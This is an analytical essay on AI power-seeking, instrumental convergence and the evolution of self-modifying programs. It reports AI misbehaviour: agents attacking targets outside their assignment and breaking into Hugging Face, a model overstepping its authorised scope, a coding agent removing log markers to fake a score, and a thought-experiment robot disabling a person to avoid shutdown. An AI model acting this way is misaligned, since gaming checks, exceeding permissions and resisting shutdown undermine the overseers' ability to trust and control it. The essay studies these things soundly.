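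Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI will not get that far ahead, because the right comparison is with people who have AI's help. They admit that in chess a person can hardly do better than to copy the machine's moves, but they expect few real tasks to be like that. Their two testable predictions are that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

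People using an AI that is trying to help them can always match it by copying its answer. To control a system that works against them, they need help from another AI that is both capable enough and loyal. So comparing AI with people who use AI brings back part of the alignment problem, though perhaps in an easier form, since the helper could be a simpler system that people understand better.

In June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and far better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This counts against the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It does not refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier test. Talking an engineer into handing over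 a password would be a much closer test of it.

The cyber results are more troubling. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment, and did so considerably more often than an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so ordinary controls have some effect. But people can remove such safeguards from freely downloadable models, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves estimate are only months behind the best ones.

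### Dominance, and what would refute the argument

If premises 2 to 4 hold, predicting when strong AI will arrive does not establish when it would become dominant. Even if a superhuman AI researcher existed in 2027, people would still have to decide which computers, bank accounts and machines to connect it to, and they could refuse. Delay alone would not protect people either, because a mediocre system that runs a country's payments could be harder to switch off than a brilliant one in a laboratory.

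*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025) sets out what both camps agree would count against the normal-technology view. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the view has failed or is no longer useful. Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. High benchmark scores would not be enough to discredit the view, because both camps expected AI to pass most existing tests soon.

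The word "deploy" makes this test less useful for judging danger. In *AI 2027*, the decisive events happen while the most capable system is still inside the company that made it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could build strong AGI inside a company, because they think it needs long experience of the outside world. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

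A more direct refutation would be an AI system that took control of computers or money without permission and kept it despite people's attempts to remove the system. The July agents gained access but did not keep it once OpenAI moved to contain them. The third premise would fail if organisations began giving untested systems unsupervised control of power grids or weapons. Both camps agree that current AI should not have such control, but organisations may not follow this advice.

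AI could also become dominant without any single event of this kind. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025) summarises a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that as AI becomes more autonomous it will absorb power from people instead of giving them more. Each transfer of power could look sensible and go to a system with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor expect instead that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, because badly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. That incentive works best when customers can see the errors and know whom to blame. They concede that it failed with social media, where the harm was hard to trace to the product and regulators were slow to act.

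## Don't Fear the Terminator: intelligence without a drive to dominate

Narayanan and Kapoor count on people to keep power away from AI. Other optimists think the danger is even smaller because an AI would not want power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, the critic of language models, argued this in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The title refers to a film in which a military computer becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

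### The argument from evolution

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, so it supplies the means but not the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing, which are built into the nervous systems of even very simple creatures as instincts. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors gain rank, which is why people tend to confuse being clever with wanting to be in charge. AI systems have not been through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun conclude that machines won't decide on their own to take over. They expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and they allow that robots might fight a third world war, but under human command.

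Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to argue that intelligence doesn't entail a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and their occasional fights are only between males. Zador and LeCun infer that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

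A few species are enough to refute the claim that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate. But these examples are about rivalry within a species, and when people have harmed other species, they have mostly had no interest in outranking them. A farmer who drains a marsh to plant wheat kills the frogs without wanting to dominate them. An AI could harm people in the same way without any instinct for dominance.

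In 2015, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued that takeover stories project the psychology of an alpha male onto machines. He wondered why nobody predicts an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* goes further and claims that only a fully Darwinian process could give a machine purposes independent of its makers. It considers two ways to build an AI. Engineers could program separate skills and join them, in which case they would also choose the machine's values and could easily stop it from changing them. Or they could copy the human brain, including its emotional centres. But those centres evolved to work with a human body, so the machine would still have to evolve for a long time before it had its own desires.

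Today's developers train language models by rewarding some outputs and not others, rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system may learn something they did not intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that received rewards for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

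### The robot that fetches coffee

Zador and LeCun's article led to a public argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell objected that a machine can have a reason to survive without having evolved one. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. If the person would switch it off on one trip in a hundred, pressing the button raises the robot's success rate from 99% to 100%, so pressing it is the best policy. The French site Parlons Futur reprints Russell's comment that this takes "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct, only the desire to fetch the coffee.

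The coffee robot is a simple case of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the general idea years earlier, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises their reasons. Whatever an agent's goal is, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it improves itself, keeps running, and passes the same goal on to its future versions. Bostrom adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Zador and LeCun's premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals is almost the same thesis. They find it reassuring because people will supply the goals, but it alarms Bostrom because a machine with a bad goal will not give it up just by becoming more intelligent.

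Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond to Russell. LeCun answered that the robot has no incentive to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He thought that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He added that designers could add terms to the goal whenever they saw new bad behaviour, much as societies pass laws. He also expected that a specialised machine built to stop a rogue one would win if the two had similar computing power.

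A safeguard solves the coffee problem as Russell stated it. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off, let a delivered coffee be worth 1 point, and let the designer subtract *c* points for pressing the button. Pressing it adds *p* to the expected reward and subtracts *c*, so the robot presses only if *p* is greater than *c*. A penalty of 1 or more is always enough. But the penalty applies only to the button, and the robot might lock the kitchen door instead. LeCun may be right that nobody would leave out safeguards but wrong that people would think of the right ones. Neither side's argument here depends on whether the robot evolved.

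Alexander Turner, who later worked on the mathematics of the problem, reviewed the discussion as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* and complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air". He thought the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system learns to seek it.

### Counting final states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to show when seeking power is the best policy for most goals. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent can reach any of *n* final states, one of which is shutdown, and stays in whichever it chooses. It cares only about the long run, so it should go to the state with the highest reward. Nobody knows what it will find rewarding, so give each state a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution,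 such as a random number between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each state has the same chance of coming out on top. So

P(shutdown is best) = 1/*n*

The chance that shutdown is the agent's best option is 50% with two final states, 10% with ten, and 0.1% with a thousand. In every other case, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues proved a more general theorem that doesn't need independent draws. It covers every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. For example, there are six ways to distribute rewards of 3, 2 and 1 among shutdown and two other final states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. They proved that, in environments with the right symmetries, the larger set of final states contains the highest reward in at least as many shuffles as the smaller set. In the video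 game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. So for most reward functions, even ones that have nothing to do with the game's score, it is best to avoid the ghosts at first.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, with each further step discounted by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state it is already in, which it cannot influence. E is the average over the goals it might have, and the fraction turns a total into a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent can move freely among *k* states or stay in any of them, its power is *k*/(*k* + 1). This gives 1/2 for shutdown (*k* = 1), 2/3 for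 two states and 10/11 for ten. The second state adds 0.17, but the eleventh adds less than 0.01. At least with these rewards, an agent that already has many options gains little from more, so it has only a weak reason to conquer the world.

The 1/*n* result also applies to every other final state. If there are a thousand final states, the agent is as unlikely to prefer any one of the others, such as standing forever in the middle of a certain room, as it is to prefer shutdown. The calculation therefore doesn't show a special aversion to shutdown. The agent is unlikely to prefer shutdown because it is one outcome among many and the agent cannot leave it.

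Thorstad shows that the result depends on how one counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and there are nine final states outside it, the same calculation gives a 91% chance that the agent prefers Dreamland. If that prediction is good, engineers could make most agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. If it is bad, because a sensible agent would see that the 91 states are practically the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict what the agent will do about shutdown.

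Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem is about optimal agents in simplified environments, whereas learned behaviour in complex ones is rarely optimal. They conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone.

### Random desires without a wish to survive

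In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that random desires are equally likely to favour either of two options. With more options, and over a series of decisions, the agent leans towards acts with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

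The last of these resembles the shutdown calculation. Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for another prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and it has no idea which it will like best, today's is the favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait. But an agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can stop and live or play Russian roulette, with the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires favour playing.

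He also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly calls an instrumental goal strictly convergent if a random agent is more likely than not to favour it in a choice between two actions, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. A prediction that superintelligence will by default destroy humanity needs something close to absolute convergence, and Gallow's biases are much weaker. Philosophers disagree even about the bias towards keeping one's desires, which he considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

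### Training is not a lottery

Nobody picks an AI's desires at random. Roman Yampolskiy lists this among the standard sceptical objections, and Gallow calls it a fair concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument. If developers train a system for a task, it seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

Thorstad illustrates the objection with a person who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes most of them criminal, but it doesn't make a decent person more likely to commit a crime, because that person's values were not chosen at random. He thinks a superintelligence with imperfect training could likewise learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. He adds that the desire for power comes in degrees. Almost everyone wants money, but few people would rob a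 bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, because people care about other things. The argument for catastrophe works only if almost nothing restrains the AI's pursuit of power.

This is a convincing reason not to treat 1/*n* as the probability that a real system will accept shutdown, but the real probability isn't necessarily higher. In many training tasks, an agent switched off halfway earns nothing for finishing the job, so training could push it towards avoiding interruption more strongly than a random draw would. Developers can also reward an agent for stopping when told to. The outcome depends on what they reward and how thoroughly they test it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the wrong kind of power-seeking.

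Thorstad acknowledges that training can go wrong. One agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as developers train systems on more varied material. As evidence, he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours for its research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

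The answer shows that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, which is progress over the agent with the bucket. But answering a question about a plan is easier than rejecting one's own plan in the middle of a long task, when the harmful step may look like a technical detail. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong.

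### Two meanings of "goal"

In 2026 the argument turned to whether AI systems have goals at all. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that much of the fear comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. He describes the goals of evolved creatures as drives that persist in every situation and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, and those of digital systems as narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self or desire to continue existing. He accepts that natural selection in the wild could eventually produce machines with drives of their own, but denies that greater intelligence would automatically bring such drives.

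Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know that it is fooling birds, but the deception still serves an interest, because the genes for the pattern spread when it works. He argues that a deployed language model has no comparable interest, since its future doesn't depend on whether it fools a user. It therefore only appears to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

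His point is about models after deployment, and training is different. If a false answer convinces the person who rates it, the developer's program adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Successful deception then becomes more common, although no organism survives or dies. This history can explain why the deception works, even if the model gains nothing from it.

In an essay for Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, dismisses the idea that AI will "grow" its own goals. He expects even a superintelligent machine to "sit there waiting for some input from us", a line that Boudry quotes. That is true of a bare language model. An agent also needs someone to start it, but it then keeps working until the task ends, so a person may give one instruction and come back the next day.

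Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, adds that developers increasingly build compound systems. One product may run dozens of specialised models for a moment each, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. Such a system has no obvious self to protect. However, a group can keep pursuing an aim after its members are replaced, as a company does when its staff change. To do this, it needs records and a way to pass on instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board for both.

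Séb Krier of Google raised a similar objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's optimistic counterpart to *AI 2027*. He thought Plan A assumed that AI capabilities must come as a unitary entity with its own drives. The AI Futures Project replied that its scenario contains many AIs with many different goals, and that people in AI companies talk about motivations because it helps them predict what the systems will do. Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, since Krier used "unitary" to mean that each system has a coherent set of goals, not that there is only one system.

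Boudry seems right about the misunderstanding, but the appeal to prediction remains a good argument. Someone playing against a chess program does well to assume that it wants to protect its queen, whether or not it wants anything. That assumption stops being useful when the game ends, because the program doesn't try to start another game or keep the computer switched on. We can test other systems the same way, by looking at how long their goals last, how many situations those goals cover, and whether the system finds another way when someone blocks the first one. These things matter more than whether the goals are real. A system could pass this test to a dangerous degree without having the kind of self that Boudry has in mind.

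### A model that overstepped its authority

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal safety tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent permitted to repair one program would overstep its scope if, for example, it also changed the settings of a server nobody had mentioned.

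One explanation is that the model imitates the human writing it learned from, which includes many stories about resourceful engineers who borrow a password to get a job done and about rebellious robots. It may continue such a pattern when a situation resembles one of those stories. Training could also create a habit. If developers mostly reward finished work and seldom check how the agent did it, the agent may learn to go ahead whenever it technically can, much as the other agent learned to collect keys. Neither explanation requires the model to have a drive for more access.

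The overstepping could also be goal-directed, with the model treating a limit on its permissions as one more obstacle to finishing the task. That would be a small-scale version of Russell's coffee robot. Training might produce either a blind habit or a general tendency to remove obstacles, so evidence that training caused the behaviour doesn't show whether it is goal-directed.

Testers could distinguish habit or imitation from goal-directed behaviour by giving a model the same task in two versions, one in which the forbidden step helps and one in which it is useless. If the model took the step in 20% of runs in both versions, habit or imitation would be the better explanation. If the model took the step in 20% of runs when the step helped and 1% when it did not, the behaviour would look goal-directed, especially if the model tried other routes after testers blocked the first. The difference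 matters because a goal-directed system should get better at evading limits as it becomes more capable, while a habit may remain clumsy or disappear with further training.

Neither explanation requires natural selection. So even if Zador and LeCun are right that AI has no evolved urge to dominate, a system may still fail to stay under human control. However, a model that exceeds its permissions to finish a task is not seeking power over people, and OpenAI was able to withhold this model.

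## Evolution inside computers, from Tierra to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zador and LeCun find AI reassuring because it has not been through natural selection. Boudry grants that natural selection in the wild could eventually give machines drives of their own, so this reassurance holds only as long as nobody lets AI evolve. Researchers have been evolving programs for more than thirty years, first in sealed simulations and more recently with language models. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether strong AI could evolve.

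### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory. According to a Stanford web page titled *Tierra*, he built it because evolution is the only process proven to produce intelligence. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray compared processor time to the energy an organism needs and memory to the space it lives in.

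He put one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, into a memory with room for 60,000. All it could do was copy itself:

1. It searched memory for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and worked out its length from them.
2. It asked the operating system for a free block of that length.
3. It copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It started the copy as a separate program and began again.

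When memory filled up, the operating system deleted programs, generally the oldest first. It also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from the original. Ray set no further goal, so selection was blind.

In ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks a program, so Ray designed a language whose programs were harder to break. It had only 32 instructions, each five bits long, which gave the ancestor 400 possible one-bit mutants. Programs also jumped to the nearest matching pattern in memory instead of to an exact address, so a jump still worked after code had moved.

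Jumping by pattern made parasites possible. A typical parasite had 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying. When it jumped to the pattern that marks the start of that code, the search found the pattern in a neighbour, and the parasite used the neighbour's code to copy itself. It was shorter than its host and so quicker to copy, but it could not reproduce without hosts nearby. Programs immune to parasites followed, and then hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites. Some hyper-parasites could reproduce only in cooperating groups, whose members passed control of the processor to one another. The University of Delaware's magazine Messenger describes the cheaters that came next, which joined these groups and kept control once they had it.

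Ray wrote that these communities showed open-ended evolution, but Tierra tends to produce most of its new ways of life early in a run and then settle into small variations. Artificial life researchers have never agreed on why, and many still regard open-ended evolution as an unsolved problem. Tierra's environment was simple, and its memory could hold at most 750 programs the size of the ancestor, whereas natural evolution involved vastly more computation.

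Tierra gives some support to both sides of the dispute about AI. Programs far too simple to want anything evolved to exploit others without anyone designing them to, which supports the fear that blind selection breeds selfish behaviour. But selection mostly favoured quick copying, which a program could achieve by getting smaller, and nothing rewarded a program for becoming more intelligent. The smallest program that could still reproduce without a host had 22 instructions, about a quarter of the ancestor's length.

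### Avida and the stepping stones

Avida, a later system of the same kind, did reward programs for solving problems. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how evolution produces complexity. Their programs copied themselves and mutated, and received extra processor time for performing logic functions on numbers they were given. The hardest function, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they match. The programs had only one basic logic operation, so performing EQU meant combining it several times in the right way. The program they all descended from could not perform any of the functions.

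EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. If rewarding the simpler functions had made no difference, all 23 successes would fall in the first group about once in 200 million experiments.

A calculation shows why the intermediate rewards matter so much. Suppose a function needs five particular mutations, each occurring in one offspring in a thousand. All five occur together in one offspring in 10^15. But if each mutation is useful as soon as it appears, it can spread through the population before the next one arrives. The five mutations then take about 5,000 offspring, a thousand for each, plus the time each mutation needs to spread. In Avida, the first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations.

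This helps the sceptics, because for strong AI to appear by itself, programs would need surroundings in which every small gain in intelligence helped them to spread. A self-copying program on the internet would benefit from being fast, small and hard to detect, but it is much less clear that being slightly better at chemistry would help it. However, Lenski and colleagues also found that no particular intermediate stage was essential, so pointing to one missing step doesn't prove that evolution could never produce strong AI.

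AI companies provide plenty of stepping stones by testing models on everything from school arithmetic to research mathematics and keeping the changes that raise the scores. The experiment therefore counts against strong AI arising by accident, but it also suggests why AI improves so quickly when people choose the rewards.

In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes a theoretical scheme without such rewards, in which programs compete for computing energy in a simulated environment and intelligence emerges because it helps them survive. Zare argues that the programs could not game a human-set score because there would be none. Tierra had no such score either, and its programs exploited one another. Somebody would also have to design an environment in which becoming slightly more intelligent helps a program survive.

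### Language models as the source of mutations

Random mutations are mostly useless or fatal. Newer systems get their variation from a language model, which can suggest changes that are likely to work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) does this for programs that people want to improve:

1. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve shows some of the best versions so far to a Gemini language model, which writes a change.
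3. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the changed program.
4. It stores the promising versions and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that frees about 0.7% of Google's computing power, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's code changes, so the cut in training time is a small case of recursive self-improvement.

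The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies such a loop to the agent that does the programming. It takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version will be better. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants:

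1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A language model looks at tasks the parent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and joins the archive if it still works.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Helpful changes included better tools for editing files and trying several solutions before choosing one. The system kept mediocre agents in its archive because their descendants might turn out well. A version that always built on the latest agent did much worse, which fits the Avida finding about stepping stones.

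The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools around its language model but never changed the model's weights. By August 2025 the best ordinary model had reached 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues used only part of that benchmark, so the comparison is rough, but conventional training was clearly not falling behind.

People decide what counts as success in both systems. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* stresses this about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents reproduce if they do well on coding benchmarks that people chose. None of them reproduces in the wild. Boudry repeats a comparison suggested by Anthropic's Claude, which likened the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics. In the terms used here, the Darwin Gödel Machine counts as breeding because its agents can rewrite themselves but not the rules for choosing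 which of them become parents, though others think that such systems are moving closer to blind selection.

Research groups have since built successors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, mention AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results, and a system that extends the idea to several agents. They see a similar process in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI says about 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the most promising results. The agents reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 putting it into a form that a proof-checking program could verify. Here too, people chose the problem, and success depended on passing a strict external test.

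### How many generations selection needs

Selection takes time even after a useful variant exists. Suppose the variant makes up a share *p* of the population and leaves 1 + *s* offspring for every one that the others leave. Its odds against the rest, *p*/(1 − *p*), are then multiplied by 1 + *s* in each generation. It makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which takes

*n* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / ln(1 + *s*)

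generations. For a variant that starts at one in a million and has a 10% advantage, *n* is about 145.

| Starting share | Generations at a 1% advantage | Generations at a 10% advantage | Generations at a 100% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 694 | 72 | 10 |
| One in a million | 1,388 | 145 | 20 |
| One in a billion | 2,083 | 217 | 30 |
| One in a trillion | 2,777 | 290 | 40 |

The number rises slowly but without limit as the starting share falls, and if nobody carries the variant, selection cannot spread it. The formula also leaves out luck. Under standard assumptions, the line of a single new mutant with a 10% advantage survives only about 18% of the time.

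Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 145 generations in two days. If a generation means training a new large model and takes six months, 145 generations take more than 70 years. AI companies could never have made their recent progress by waiting for slightly better models to outbreed the rest.

Lo and Zhao compare selection with faster ways to adapt. Their model resembles a plant whose seeds can sprout early or late, where only one choice succeeds each year. If early sprouting succeeds in 60% of years, the plant's line grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its seeds sprout early. Lo and Zhao measure how badly adapted a population is by the growth it loses through getting this proportion wrong. In their main example, the chance that early sprouting succeeds jumps from 40% to 60%, and only one plant in 10,000 already has the right proportion. They count the generations until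 the lost growth falls to 1% of its initial value:

- **Darwinian evolution** takes about 145 generations. Offspring inherit a fixed proportion, and the better-adapted line slowly takes over.
- **Lamarckian evolution** takes 22. Each generation also learns, closes 10% of the remaining gap and passes the improvement on.
- **Agent-directed evolution** takes 6.2. Before it learns, each generation also tries a variant that closes a random share of the gap, up to half. With ten variants to choose from, it takes 3.9.

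The lost growth depends roughly on the square of the error, so cutting it to 1% means cutting the error to about a tenth. Learning leaves 90% of the error each time, and 0.9^22 is just under 0.1. Selection alone has to wait until the better-adapted line makes up about 90% of the population. Its odds grow by about 8.4% a generation, so the formula gives 114 generations to reach half and 27 more to reach 90%, close to the simulated 145. (The match with the 145 in the table is a coincidence, since the inputs differ.)

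The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. Every variant the agent tries moves in the right direction, and the Darwinian population has no mutations that could help it. If learning closed less than 7.8% of the gap per generation, selection would be faster in the long run. Lo and Zhao also measure speed in generations rather than hours, and a small program can copy itself far faster than an agent can test a new version of itself. Still, their main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Learning can improve everyone in a population at once, whereas selection alone has to wait for rare individuals to multiply.

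### AI that designs its own descendants

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what happens when AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore models evolution as a branching tree in which no line returns to an earlier design. In this model, a program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

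His first result is that fitness need not rise, because a program could design a slightly worse successor, which could design a worse one still. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is ahead by 3 to 2, but after ten it is still at 3 and B's has reached 1,024. Selection therefore favours programs that are good at designing successors, even if they are worse at everything else.

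Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only produce copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness their lineage has already reached.

The fittest programs may not be the ones people want. Harris shows that if a program gains computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the people who evaluate it, evolution selects for both. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but programs can cheat on tests too. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which Zhang and colleagues used markers in the logs to detect when coding agents falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

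Lo and Zhao prove a related result for an agent whose evaluator has the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets it to the wrong target sooner. Selection can eventually correct the error if real success determines which agents reproduce, but this may be very slow. If the right proportion of early seeds is 60% and the evaluator aims for 55%, the well-adapted line grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting at one in 10,000 of the population, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half. This correction does not occur in a laboratory that picks successors by their test scores.

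Harris leaves communication between AI systems out of his model and assumes that the systems don't adjust their designs to what people do. Leaving out communication is a serious omission, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages. He also assumes that people keep control of the computers, which is part of the dispute.

### Does it matter that AI will not evolve?

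If directed search can do in six generations what selection does in 145, people who want strong AI have no reason to wait for it to evolve. The claim that it will not evolve may then be true but largely irrelevant to how soon strong AI could arrive. As Lo and Zhao note, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin anticipated this in 1991. They thought that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Evolution would then be far faster, because improvements would be designed and passed directly to offspring.

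The claim still matters for the question of motives. Blind selection tends to produce things that are good at getting copied, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for how well they fix software faults. An agent bred this way might still seek power to help with its task, or cheat on the test, but it has no history that would give it an urge to reproduce.

This difference depends on people continuing to set the tests. If AI systems chose their own successors, breeding would turn into blind selection, and it could be fast because the changes would be designed rather than random. Sceptics who say that AI will not evolve usually have slow, random mutation in mind, so their argument does not apply to blind selection acting on designed changes.

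### Can a language model evolve?

In AlphaEvolve, the language model suggests mutations but does not reproduce. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, made the model itself reproduce. He gave a small model a "genome", a text that is both a program and the next model's training data. When prompted, the model writes out the genome. A sealed environment runs it, which builds a new model and trains it on the same text. The new model then writes out the genome, and any mistakes it makes are the mutations.

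The first genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a network of about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in the others was fatal, because nearly any change broke the code. Ray had tried to avoid this brittleness. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, some mutations became harmless and later generations inherited them.

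He then let a deliberately bad copier evolve in a population of 100 with a limited computing budget. In 16 generations the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% because two mutations spread through the population. In an earlier version that rewarded only fast reproduction, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Those offspring could not copy themselves, so the population died out in the next generation.

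Through selection, a model's descendants also learned a simple task, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. This was selective breeding, because Hintze chose the task and picked parents by their scores. Parts of the genome that he didn't select for slowly decayed, including a list of facts in a separate lineage.

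Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried copying the weights directly with small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. They started at 50% on the block task and on average reached only 57–60%. At the highest rate most died out, but twelve survived because in each of them a mutation had turned the line of code that changes the weights into a comment, so every later copy was exact. Such programs outcompete others because they have no broken offspring, but without variation they cannot evolve further. Living things cannot escape mutation in this way. This is a stronger reason to doubt that AI will evolve by itself than its lack of an evolutionary past, because it would apply even to an escaped model that was copying itself freely.

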